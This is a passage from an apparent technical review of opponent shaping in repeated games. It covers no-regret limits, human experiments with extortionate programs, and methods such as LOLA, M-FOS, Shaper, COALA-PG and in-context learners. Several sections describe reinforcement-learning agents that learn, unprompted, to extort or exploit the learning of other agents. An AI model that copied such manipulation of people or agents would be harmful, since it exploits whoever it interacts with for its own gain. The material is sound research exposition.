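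Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to hold an optimizer to roughly its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is a game where an optimizer beats that value by a margin proportional to the number of rounds. In this game, the optimizer earns an extra R/2 from a learner with swap regret R. The game is contrived, with N moves for the learner and 2^N for the optimizer, so the theorem doesn't show that such learners are vulnerable in any particular game of interest.

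All these limits concern long games, and 100 rounds may not be long. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the optimizer can gain r/ε a round from a learner with average regret r, for r up to some small threshold ε. With ε = 0.01, an average regret of only 0.005 gives the optimizer 0.5 a round. The total regret of standard algorithms grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so over 100 rounds their average regret is about a tenth of a point per round, up to constants. With that much regret, the no-regret guarantee does very little to limit the optimizer's gain.

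According to the same work, having no swap regret is also not enough to guarantee the cap in Bayesian games, where players hold private information, or in extensive-form games, where play unfolds over several moves. An iterated prisoner's dilemma in which the learner chooses among whole rules of play is an extensive-form game. The theorems therefore do not readily protect a learner that takes the other player's reactions into account, which is the kind that can be extorted.

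The optimizer can also do worse when it faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value. It can still guarantee the correlated Stackelberg value, a related quantity that allows the learners to answer its commitment with coordinated play.

### Extorting people

Every calculation of an extortioner's profit assumes that the victim ends up doing what earns the victim the most. Hilbe and colleagues tested this with 60 students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg, who each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earned €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.50 and the other player nothing. The experimenters didn't tell the students that their opponent was a program or how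 long the game would last.

The program played one of four zero-determinant strategies, two extortionate and two generous. The stronger extortionate strategy gave the program three times the student's share of whatever the players earned above the mutual-defection payoff. It cooperated with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation, with probability 0.538 after it had defected on a cooperating student, and never otherwise. The generous strategies always cooperated after the student cooperated and sometimes after the student defected, so the program bore the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff. In all four treatments, a student would have maximised expected earnings by cooperating in every round.

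| Program | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, as the theory requires, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. Strong extortion would have earned about €0.37 a round against a fully cooperative student, but students cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortion, compared with 67.7 per cent against generosity. Students also earned less against strong extortion, averaging €7.65 compared with €16.78 against strong generosity, excluding a €10 fee for turning up.

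Hilbe and colleagues estimated that when a student facing strong extortion cut cooperation by 10 per cent, the student lost €0.011 a round and the program lost €0.029. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generosity. More than half of all participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Slow learning could also explain the low cooperation, but Hilbe and colleagues doubted that it was the full explanation, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

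Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, separated the two explanations. They tested the strong extortion and strong generosity programs against 256 students, with payoffs multiplied by ten to give points. They varied whether the game lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds and whether the students knew they faced a program. Among students who did not know, the generous program again earned more in the shorter game and led by more in the longer one. Their cooperation with the extortioner also declined over the longer game, so extra practice alone did not make people give in. When students knew but played the shorter game, the two programs tied.

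Extortion earned more than generosity only when the students knew they were playing a program and played 500 rounds. It then averaged 2.943 points a round, against 2.263 for generosity. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. In the final 60 rounds the program averaged 3.127, slightly more than the 3 points of mutual cooperation but far below the 3.727 it would have earned from a player who always cooperated. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. If so, successful extortion requires a victim that cares only about its own reward and a game long enough for the victim to learn.

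Experiments between human players gave similar results. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that participants tried to extort, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned more than their partners but less than generous players in a separate treatment, until a €10 bonus made up the difference. The extortioners' partners often defected in response, even though this lowered their own earnings, and it did not make the extortioners more cooperative.

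Extortion was profitable without any bonus when one player had more power than the other. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where partners could be replaced, 13 extortionate players in the stronger position averaged 27.1 cents a round, while 16 others in that position averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, but cooperated no less than the partners of the fairer players.

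## How is a sequence model trained to shape co-players that learn in their weights?

Training on single-episode returns gives an agent no credit for influencing a co-player that learns by updating its weights. Researchers first addressed this by adding the co-player's next update to the agent's objective. Later methods extend the objective over many episodes, which makes it possible to train a sequence model that observes its co-player's learning.

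### Differentiating through the co-player's update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule known as LOLA. Let φ be the agent's weights, as before, and θ the co-player's. J₁(φ, θ) is the agent's expected return and J₂(φ, θ) the co-player's. A naive learner moves its weights by Δθ = η∇θJ₂, a step of size η in the direction that raises its own return. An ordinary agent tries to raise J₁(φ, θ), whereas a LOLA agent tries to raise J₁(φ, θ + Δθ), its return after the co-player's next update. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that LOLA treats Δθ as a function of φ, so the agent's gradient includes its own effect on what the co-player learns. For small updates, the agent's step is

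Δφ = δ ∇φJ₁ + δη (∇θJ₁)ᵀ ∇φ∇θJ₂

where δ is the agent's step size. The term δ∇φJ₁ is the ordinary gradient step. In the added term, ∇φ∇θJ₂ measures how a change in the agent's weights would redirect the co-player's update, and ∇θJ₁ measures how much the agent would gain from a change in the co-player's weights.

Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q in every round, and the agent cooperates with probability p after each cooperation and never otherwise. Over a long game, the agent's average reward per round is q(2 − p) and the co-player's is q(2p − 1). The ordinary gradient for p is −q, because the agent loses 1 each time it cooperates. In the term LOLA adds, ∇θJ₁ is 2 − p and ∇φ∇θJ₂ is 2, so the LOLA gradient for p is −q + 2η(2 − p). At p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, this equals −0.5 + 2.8η. LOLA therefore raises p if the co-player's learning rate η is above about 0.18 and lowers p if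 η is below that.

Lowering p would be a mistake for an agent that looks more than one update ahead. With η = 0.1, raising p by 0.1 for one episode reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 a round in that episode and leaves q higher by 0.02 afterwards. The higher q increases its reward by 0.028 a round in every later episode, so the agent makes up the loss after two of them. LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it doesn't account for this longer-term gain.

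The rule did work where one update was enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent playing a naive learner earned 0.72 a round and the learner earned 0.46, while two naive learners earned about 0 each. These figures are 2 points higher than those Foerster and colleagues reported, because their payoffs are all 2 points lower than the ones used here.

LOLA also needs the co-player's weights, or a model of them inferred from its moves. It performs worse with an inferred model, as Foerster and colleagues found in the Coin Game, a grid world where a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. When pairs of LOLA agents had access to each other's weights, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour, compared with about 60 per cent when they used inferred models. LOLA must also assume how the co-player learns. It assumes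 a naive learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes it inconsistent against any other kind of learner, including another LOLA agent.

### Treating many episodes as one

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, call LOLA "myopic" because it anticipates only a few of the co-player's updates. Their method, M-FOS, plays a meta-game in which each step is a whole episode of the underlying game. At each step, a meta-policy chooses the agent's policy for the next episode, and the reward is that episode's return. The co-player updates its weights between steps, so its learning is part of the meta-game's dynamics. Reinforcement learning on the total return over 100 episodes therefore rewards the agent for influencing that learning, without second derivatives or a model of the learning rule.

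On the payoff scale used here, M-FOS earned 1.49 a round against a naive learner, which earned −0.14. Against the same kind of learner, LOLA earned 0.70 and the learner 0.48. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating often enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, which kept the learner oscillating. The learner could have secured 0 by always defecting, but its gradient steps were too small to keep up with the agent's changes of policy.

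When Lu and colleagues let the co-player see the agent's next policy and compute a best response to it, M-FOS earned 1.29 a round with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. This co-player left no lag to exploit, so the agent settled for something like steady extortion. Against the learner, M-FOS earned 1.49 when trained with policy gradients but 1.26 when trained with a genetic algorithm, and the learner earned 0.31 in that second case.

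For larger games, M-FOS used one network to play each episode and another to guide it between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) merged the two into Shaper, a single recurrent network. Shaper's running summary of the game carries over between episodes and resets only after the last one.

One experiment tested whether the memory carried across episodes mattered by having a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma stop learning, without warning, after two episodes. Shaper earned 1.2 per round on the present scale, against 0.75 for a version that lost its memory after every episode. Once the co-player's policy froze, the full version switched to the best response, defecting against cooperative and uncooperative policies alike.

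Khan and colleagues also tested matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if the two moves match and the other wins 1 if they differ. Shaper won 0.9 a round from naive learners. Against any sequence of moves, one of the two constant strategies at least breaks even, so these learners had an average regret of at least 0.9. The limits on exploitation that Deng and colleagues proved for no-regret learners therefore don't apply to them.

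Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies. This method makes many randomly altered copies of the weights, scores each copy by its total reward over the chain of episodes, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, playing naive learners, it did much better than policy gradients:

| Agent | Training method | Agent's reward per episode |
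|---|---|---|
| Shaper | Evolution strategies | 22.4 |
| M-FOS | Evolution strategies | 15.5 |
| M-FOS | Policy gradients | 7.4 |
| Naive learner, trained alongside another | Policy gradients | 5.6 |

Khan and colleagues concluded that only evolutionary training worked in games with such long horizons. They also questioned some earlier evidence from the Coin Game, including the M-FOS results, because an agent that already knows the game can take every coin before a beginner reaches any. This stops the beginner from learning and looks like successful shaping.

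### One long context and many parallel games

Meulemans and colleagues kept Shaper's single network that remembers across episodes but trained it with policy gradients, a method they call COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). The method chains M episodes of T steps each into a meta-episode. The naive learner updates its weights after every episode, while the agent updates its weights only after the meta-episode ends.

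The outcome of a single game is too noisy for a naive learner to learn much from, so it plays B games at once with the same weights and makes one update from all of them. The agent also plays all B games, with a copy in each that uses the same weights φ. Each copy reads the full history of its own game, across episode boundaries, but not the histories of the other games. Meulemans and colleagues could have given the agent one policy that reads all B games together, but that policy couldn't have played a single game against another long-context agent.

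| | Prisoner's dilemma | CleanUp-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode (T) | 10 | 64 |
| Episodes per meta-episode (M) | 20 | 100 |
| Parallel games (B) | 16 | 32 |
| Steps in each copy's history (MT) | 200 | 6,400 |
| Learner updates that can affect the agent's reward | 19 | 99 |

CleanUp-lite is a small grid-world game about sharing the work of cleaning a river. The last row is one less than the number of episodes because the update after the final episode can't affect play.

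The network is a small Hawk model, a recurrent network whose recurrent layer is 32 units wide. Its computing time and memory grow in proportion to the length of the history. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each step attends to all earlier ones, so a history of 6,400 steps involves about 20 million pairs. Meulemans and colleagues chose Hawk because it scales better with history length and because large versions match transformers in performance.

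In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the network receives either one of the four possible outcomes of the previous round or a marker for the start of an episode. The marker recurs every ten rounds, so a network that remembers the whole meta-episode can in principle count how many episodes remain. The naive learner can't do this because it sees only the current game.

### The learning-aware policy gradient

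The objective J(φ) is the agent's total reward over the meta-episode, averaged over the B games. Let k number the games and t the steps from 1 to MT, so that aₖₜ is the agent's move in game k at step t and hₖₜ is the history it has read there. Theorem 3.1 in Meulemans and colleagues' paper gives the gradient as

∇J(φ) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ ∇log π(aₖₜ | hₖₜ) · (Nₖₜ + Lₜ) / B ]

Nₖₜ is the agent's reward in game k from step t to the end of the current episode. Lₜ is its reward in all B games together, over all later episodes.

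The formula is an ordinary policy gradient applied to a larger environment that contains the B games, the learner's weights and the learner's update rule. The update rule depends on φ only through the agent's moves, so it drops out of the derivation, just as the co-player's reactions did in the 100-round game. The resulting gradient credits each move with all later rewards in all B games, divided by B because the objective is an average. But the learner's weights don't change until the episode ends, so a move in one game can't affect the other games before then. The other games' rewards in the current episode add only noise, so the theorem leaves them out.

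The formula departs in three places from what a programmer would get by treating each game as a separate sample.

- A move gets credit for the later rewards of every game, averaged over the batch, because the learner carries what it learned from that move into all of them.
- The gradient adds up the contributions of the B games and doesn't average them. The learner averages its update over the batch, so a single move shifts that update by only about 1/B of what the same move would achieve if the agent made it in all the games. Adding up B such small effects restores the signal.
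- The reward from the current episode carries a factor of 1/B, which keeps it in proportion to the later rewards.

LOLA needs second derivatives because it computes how the co-player's update would change with φ. COALA-PG instead measures this by trial and error. The co-player updates from games that contain random moves, so the agent can learn which moves led to which later rewards, as with any other delayed consequence. Meulemans and colleagues show that their theorem covers an objective close to LOLA's as a special case, in which the agent remembers only the current episode and the simulated learners start from the other agents' current weights. They also acknowledge that LOLA can extract more detailed information when it has an accurate model of the co-player. A poor model can make its gradient worse than having no model.

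### How the shaping signal gets lost

When trained by policy gradient, M-FOS uses nearly the same formula but omits the factor 1/B on the current episode's reward, so a move's credit is Nₖₜ + Lₜ/B. The difference matters a lot with 16 games.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point each time it repays the co-player, and that repaying once in each of the 16 games would earn it 5 more points per game in later episodes. If the games contribute equally to the co-player's update, repaying in only one of them raises later earnings by 5/16 of a point per game, or 5 points in total across the 16 games. The table shows how much credit each rule gives the repayment. The "batch-unaware" rule is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the 16 games as unrelated.

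| Rule | Credit for the cost now | Credit for the later gain | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −1/16 | 5/16 | +0.25 |
| M-FOS | −1 | 5/16 | −0.69 |
| Batch-unaware | −1/16 | 5/256 | −0.04 |

Only COALA-PG reinforces accepting the initial loss for the later gain. Under the M-FOS rule, training encourages this only if the gain is more than 16 times the loss, and the threshold doubles with 32 games. The batch-unaware rule has the same threshold, because its credit here is the M-FOS credit divided by 16, which scales the whole gradient without changing its direction. The two rules performed identically in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. Meulemans and colleagues measured the gradient during training and found that, under both rules, the part from later episodes was very small compared with the part from the current one.

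Lu and colleagues' paper doesn't explain how M-FOS handles the learner's batch, so Meulemans and colleagues worked out the rule from the published code for their reconstruction, which uses the same single network as their own method. The batch rule doesn't affect Lu and colleagues' results in the prisoner's dilemma, because they computed returns exactly there instead of estimating them from a batch of sampled games.

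The missing factor may also help explain why Khan and colleagues found policy gradients so much weaker than evolution strategies. An evolutionary method scores each set of weights by its total reward, without dividing credit among moves, so it can't weigh the current episode wrongly. However, COALA-PG hasn't been tested in Khan and colleagues' games, and long horizons make policy gradients noisy even when the weighting is right.

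### When the ordinary policy gradient is already correct

With B = 1, the theorem's formula reduces to the ordinary policy gradient for a single game of MT steps, which credits each move with all the rewards that follow it. The correction is therefore needed because the learner pools several games into one update. An agent facing a learner that updated after every game could use the ordinary policy gradient, provided the agent trained on the whole chain of episodes.

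When the co-players are other long-context agents, the parallel games are independent and the ordinary gradient is correct at any batch size, so Meulemans and colleagues switch to it for those games. The theorem's formula would give the same gradient on average, but the estimate would be noisier because it would include rewards from unrelated games.

For two agents that read all 200 rounds, a "meta-episode" is then just a 200-round episode with a start marker every ten rounds.

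COALA-PG doesn't need access to a naive learner's weights or update rule, but it does need the learner to restart from its initial weights for every meta-episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, each update of the agent used 128 meta-episodes, so a full training run of 3,000 updates went through 384,000 complete learning histories. Few real co-players would allow this. A co-player that learns in context, by contrast, starts over whenever a new episode begins with an empty record.

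### Extorting naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues first removed sampling noise. They gave both players the five-probability policies, for which the expected return has an exact formula, and trained the agent by following the exact gradient of its reward over the learner's whole course of learning. The agent learned to extort the naive learner. Across 64 runs, zero-determinant extortion strategies fitted the learned policies well and random policies badly.

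The agent learned this even when it began as a constant defector. Constant defection was harder to escape with the counting co-player in the 100-round game, because a rare extra repayment almost never completed the three that co-player required. A naive learner has no such threshold. Each repayment nudges its next update a little towards cooperation, so even a small change in the agent's policy brings some cooperation in return. The learners also started from random policies, so there was some cooperation to repay from the beginning.

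An agent with five fixed probabilities can't change its behaviour as the learner changes, but training on the learner's whole history still teaches it a good fixed rule. A sequence model can track the learner's progress and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

In the main experiment, the sequence model played 16 parallel games of 20 ten-round episodes against naive learners only. The learners started out cooperating about half the time and updated their weights by actor-critic, the family of algorithms that Weis and colleagues use for their model-free agents. COALA-PG agents extorted them and earned considerably more than agents trained with the other rules. The COALA-PG agent kept defection low early in the meta-episode, and towards the end it exploited the cooperation it had built up. The M-FOS agent defected from the start and earned less. The search for training settings selected the same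 ones for every method, so differences in tuning don't explain the gap. The results come from five runs per method.

Exploiting the learner late makes sense for an agent that can tell how many episodes are left. In the LOLA example with η = 0.1, the agent recovers the reward it gives up through extra repayment only if at least two more episodes follow. In the final episode, the agent can't gain from the learner's next update, so its only remaining reason to cooperate is that the learner may still react within the same ten rounds. This is the problem of the known last round, at the level of episodes instead of rounds.

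### Getting a naive player to clean the river

In CleanUp-lite, cooperation takes a sequence of moves rather than the single move it takes in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players move around a 5-by-4 grid with a river along one side and an orchard along the other. Picking an apple earns 1 point. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. At three patches they stop growing. Each game starts with three, so nobody can eat until someone cleans. Cleaning earns no points itself, so each player would prefer to harvest while the other cleans. A player can also zap the other from up to two cells away, with a 90 per cent chance of freezing them for five steps.

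Naive learners are slow to learn this game from scratch, and the meta-episode lasted 100 episodes of 64 steps. Agents trained with COALA-PG earned higher returns against naive learners than agents trained with the other rules, and they influenced the learners in two ways. The learners zapped less throughout the meta-episode, which left both players more time to harvest. They also cleaned significantly more than the COALA-PG agent did, so the river was cleaner and the orchard fuller.

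The naive learner did most of the cleaning but still earned more than learners did against the other agents. As with extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's best response benefited both the agent and the learner. The gap between the two players' cleaning times was also smaller with COALA-PG than with the other rules.

The comparison is limited to one shaping method and others that largely fail to shape, with five runs per method in a game with 20 cells. The learner earned more with this agent than with worse-trained ones, but that does not mean it got a fair share of the apples.

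## Does ordinary reinforcement learning produce in-context learners, and agents that exploit them?

COALA-PG trains an agent over whole chains of episodes and needs a special gradient formula, because its co-players learn by updating their weights. If the co-players learn in context instead, neither should be necessary. Weis and colleagues tested this in a paper posted in February 2026, using single 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma and no term for the co-player's learning. They first trained agents that work out during the game what sort of opponent they face. Then they froze the weights of one and trained a new agent against it. The new agents learned to exploit the frozen ones under two training methods, though this was shown only in this game.

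### The game and the pool of opponents

In each round, an agent observes the outcome of the previous round, with its own move listed first. In the first round, it observes a start marker instead. Its record begins empty in every game.

The full training pool contains two kinds of player. The learning agents have a recurrent network that reads the whole game, and training changes their weights. The others are static policies with five probabilities that Weis and colleagues draw uniformly between 0 and 1. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a random static policy. Its input doesn't identify the opponent, so it can tell which kind it faces only from the opponent's moves.

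Agents trained in this full pool end up cooperating with each other because of how two exploiters behave when they meet. To isolate the earlier steps of that process, Weis and colleagues also trained agents on parts of the pool, with only the static policies in one experiment and only a frozen learner in the next.

In their weights, the learning agents are naive learners, and nobody gives them a model of how a co-player learns.

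### Two ways to train the agents

Weis and colleagues ran every experiment with two algorithms. The simpler is independent advantage actor-critic, or A2C, a standard method that needs no model of the game. The network has one output for the next move and another that predicts the discounted reward still to come. If it predicts 40 points before a move, the move earns 2, and it predicts 39 points afterwards, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the move did 2 + 0.99 × 39 − 40 = 0.61 points better than expected. Training makes that move more likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the agent from settling on one move too early.

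The other algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is their own. Its network learns to predict the next item in the record of a game, whether that item is an observation, a reward or the agent's own move. It can therefore simulate both the opponent and the agent itself. Before each move, the agent uses the network to play out the next 15 rounds many times, starting once with cooperation and once with defection, and averages the simulated rewards. It then chooses with probabilities

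π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a))

where x is the history so far, p(a | x) is the network's prediction of the agent's own move, Q(x, a) is the average simulated reward after move a, and β is a constant that controls how strongly reward counts. Suppose the network predicts cooperation half the time, and cooperation comes out 10 points ahead in the simulations. With β = 0.01, the value that Weis and colleagues give, the odds of cooperating rise by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, and the agent cooperates 52.5 per cent of the time.

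For a single decision, the formula gives exactly the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour the agent's network predicts. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β is one divided by the constant of proportionality.

Over a whole game the problem is harder, because changing behaviour in round 5 also changes the histories that arise from round 6 onwards. Weis and colleagues avoid this by valuing each move as if the agent kept to its current behaviour before and after it. They prove that this simplified objective has the same value and slope as the exact one at the agent's current behaviour. A small enough change that improves one therefore also improves the other, and β limits how much the agent's behaviour changes at once.

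The network has learned how opponents respond to different histories, so the simulated opponent reacts to the simulated moves. The agent's estimates therefore include any benefit of influencing the opponent within those 15 rounds.

The network first learns to predict 200,000 games between random static policies. In each of 30 phases, the agent then plays 20,000 more games with the reweighted probabilities, and the researchers train a freshly initialised network on all the games collected so far. The new network's predictions for the agent include the better moves, and the next reweighting starts from those predictions. Keeping the old games makes training more stable, because the data changes whenever the agent's behaviour does.

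Both methods use a gated recurrent unit, a network that learns what to keep in its running summary and what to overwrite. With a summary of 128 numbers and inputs of 32 numbers, it has about 62,000 weights.

| | A2C | Predictive Policy Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| What the network learns | Which move to make, and how much reward to expect | The next observation, reward and own move |
| How the agent values a move | Rewards received after it, compared with the expected reward | Average reward over 15 simulated rounds |
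| Games of training data | 2,048 per batch in the two experiments below | 200,000 at the start, then 20,000 in each of 30 phases |
| Independent runs | 5 | 10 |

PPI needs far fewer games than A2C. Weis and colleagues compared the two methods in the full pool early in training, before either had converged. PPI had reached phase 8 and played about 350,000 games in total. A2C had made 70,000 updates with batches of 4,096, or about 287 million games if each item in a batch is one game.

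### Learning to recognise an opponent

The first experiment used only the random static policies as opponents. This made the agent's task harder than learning to play well against a single policy, because the best response differs between policies.

Constant defection does well in this pool. Averaged over all the random policies, an opponent cooperates half the time whatever constant rule the agent follows, so always defecting earns 1 point a round, the same as mutual cooperation, and always cooperating earns 0. Constant cooperation beats constant defection against a particular opponent only if it raises the opponent's long-run cooperation rate by more than 50 percentage points, because the agent gains 2 points each time the opponent cooperates and loses 1 point each time it cooperates itself. Integrating over the uniform distribution shows that this holds for only about 7 per cent of random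 policies. An agent that always chose the better constant rule for each opponent would gain only about 0.02 points a round over constant defection.

The agent can gain more with rules that cooperate after some outcomes and not others. For example, an opponent might start cooperating only after the agent has cooperated, and then never stop. If the agent always defects, this opponent may defect for the whole game. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 1 a round. The best response is to cooperate until the opponent does, then defect and earn 2 in every remaining round. The agent can't use such a rule until it knows which kind of opponent it has, and it has 100 rounds to find out and benefit.

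An ideal player would estimate the opponent's probabilities of cooperating by counting. If each probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the opponent has cooperated k times out of n after a given outcome, the best estimate for that outcome is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Three cooperations in four tries give an estimate of 4/6, or 67 per cent. The agent can learn what its opponent does after mutual cooperation only by cooperating, so gathering information can lose it points. Ordinary training rewards an agent for giving up those points when the information lets it earn them back before round 100.

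The recurrent network learned to adapt in this way. When Weis and colleagues tested the trained PPI agent against specific static policies, it quickly moved towards the best response to each one during the game, with its weights fixed. A2C agents did the same. Because they started from random weights and never saw the game simulated, their result is cleaner evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce in-context learning here. Early in training in the full pool, agents of both types also adapted to their opponents, defecting at a high rate once an opponent had turned out to be a static policy unlike tit-for-tat.

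These experiments measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the network holds anything like the counts of an ideal player. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looks for a similar estimate of the opponent in a language model that plays the prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies. The model sees the last ten rounds but isn't told the name of the game or the opponent's type. In round 14 of one game against a player that always cooperates, the paper reads off the probability the model gives to each type of opponent after every sentence of its reasoning. The probability that the model defects rises sharply only after it has settled on the correct type. A best response requires this order, identifying the opponent before exploiting it, but one game is only an illustration.

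### Earlier agents that adapted in context

*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a model that adapts to different opponents and exploits them without changing its weights, in games where play unfolds over several moves. Earlier methods often fitted an explicit model of the opponent during play, whereas this model's knowledge of opponents is implicit in the network. The length of its context limits how many opponents it can model, and a longer context makes the network larger and increases the compute needed for training.

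TAO (Transformer Against Opponents) trains on recorded games instead of playing new ones. According to a description reproduced in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), it collects an unknown opponent's moves in a context window during play and adapts to them without gradient updates. Its designers argue that this is equivalent to Bayesian posterior sampling, in which an agent picks a candidate for the opponent's policy with probability proportional to how well it fits the evidence, then plays accordingly. Counting an opponent's cooperations applies the same idea in a game small enough to work out by hand.

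The closest precursor to PPI is OMIS, from *Opponent Modeling with In-Context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024). OMIS is a transformer with three in-context parts: an actor that learns best responses, an imitator that predicts the opponent's moves, and a critic that estimates future reward. During play, it uses all three to search ahead and improve the actor's choice. PPI performs the same functions with a single network that predicts everything, and simulates ahead instead of using a separate critic. In competitive, cooperative and mixed games against unknown opponents that changed during play, OMIS adapted more effectively and stably than the other methods tested. By contrast, the opponents in the first experiment of Weis and colleagues never change.

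Simulating an opponent can also leave out the opponent's learning. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model negotiates repeatedly with the same partner, while a second model reads the past negotiations and plays the partner in simulations. The second model imitates the partner's average behaviour over all earlier episodes, as if the partner were stationary. The simulation can predict how the partner would reply to an offer, but not how the offer would change the partner's later behaviour. PPI's network predicts each move from the full, ordered history of the game, so it can in principle represent a partner that is learning.

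These projects all aimed to build agents that adapt well. Weis and colleagues then tested what happens to an adaptive agent when another agent trains against it.

### Training against a frozen learner

The second experiment freezes the weights of the agent that learned to recognise static policies, then trains a new agent with it as the only opponent. The frozen agent still adapts in context during every game.

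The frozen learner had no reason to learn to resist pressure, because it trained only against static policies. A static policy's five probabilities never change, so refusing to cooperate could not make it more generous. An agent trained this way learns to treat its opponent's rule as fixed, like the easily extorted co-player in the earlier 100-round example.

Under both algorithms, the new agent learned to extort the frozen learner. Weis and colleagues report that it took the larger share of the reward by pushing the learner into unequal cooperation. Neither algorithm tells the agent to extort or includes a term for the learner's adaptation. M-FOS agents had earlier learned extortion in their meta-game without being told to, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) counts this among its examples of agents rediscovering strategies that theorists had only recently identified.

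The A2C exploiter earned about 1.25 points a round and the PPI exploiter about 0.9. These numbers alone say a good deal about how the games went. With these payoffs, the exploiter's average reward equals twice the learner's cooperation rate minus its own. The learner's reward follows from the same two rates, which gives these limits:

| Exploiter | Exploiter's reward | Learner's cooperation rate | Learner's reward |
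|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | about 1.25 | at least 62.5 per cent | at most 0.5 |
| PPI | about 0.9 | at least 45 per cent | at most 1.05 |

The A2C exploiter must have treated the learner unequally, because it earned more than the 1 that mutual cooperation gives each player. Its reward matches what an extortioner with factor 2.5 would earn from a learner that always cooperated, leaving the learner 0.5. The PPI exploiter's 0.9 is compatible with almost fair play, since in the earlier 100-round example an agent that always repaid cooperation averaged 0.96, while the extortioner that repaid it 60 per cent of the time averaged 1.34. The evidence that the PPI agent extorts is therefore the unequal split that Weis and colleagues plot over training and play. Their text gives no separate number for the learner.

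Even 0.9 is a large gain over constant defection, which would earn about 0 against a learner that had recognised it. Training on the return of a single game was enough to produce that gain.

### Why one exploiter earned more than the other

Weis and colleagues suggest that the gap between 1.25 and 0.9 may arise because the frozen PPI learner is harder to exploit than the frozen A2C learner, or because A2C finds better exploiting strategies. Their design can't separate these explanations, because each exploiter faced a learner trained by the same method as itself. Training an A2C exploiter against the frozen PPI learner, and a PPI exploiter against the frozen A2C learner, would show how much each factor contributes.

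They favour neither explanation outright, but they point out that the A2C exploiter's play has an irregular shape over the game, which suggests a complex adversarial strategy fitted to that particular network. The PPI exploiter's play looks more like steady extortion. This difference affects how far the result generalises, because steady extortion works on any learner that moves towards its best response, while a strategy fitted to one network may fail against another trained in the same way.

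Learners between these two extremes also have a weakness, which a perfectly rational learner would share if it believed its opponent's rule never changed. A learner that counts as described above, and expects its opponent's move to depend only on its own last move, does better by cooperating if the opponent's chance of cooperating is more than one half higher after the learner cooperates than after it defects. If the exploiter has cooperated after all 20 of the learner's cooperations and after none of its 5 defections, the learner estimates these chances as 21/22 and 1/7, so it cooperates.

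If the exploiter now starts to defect in every round, it earns 2 points each time until the learner's estimated chance of repayment falls below the required 64 per cent. This takes eleven betrayals, because after ten the estimate is still 21/32, or 66 per cent. A learner that expected opponents to change would give more weight to recent rounds and stop sooner. The frozen learners had never met an opponent that changed its rule, so their training would favour this kind of slow reaction, although Weis and colleagues did not test for it.

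PPI's 15-round horizon may have weakened its exploiter, since A2C learned from rewards up to the end of the game. Some of the gap between the two exploiters could also come from tuning. Weis and colleagues searched over the learning rate and four other settings for A2C in each experiment and kept the best-performing combination, but they describe no such search for PPI and used one value of β throughout.

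Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a test that would help to tell these possibilities apart. Their agent, DUOS, shapes naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, updating its policy between matches with a rule it learned in training. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4 per cent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed from the start at its final policy, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so DUOS's changes over time had produced the learner's cooperation. A similar test for the frozen in-context learner would replace the exploiter with the simple five-probability policy that best fits the exploiter's moves. If the learner still gave in, steady extortion would explain the result. If it didn't, the explanation would be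 the exploiter's changes during the game.

### What a small network and one game leave open

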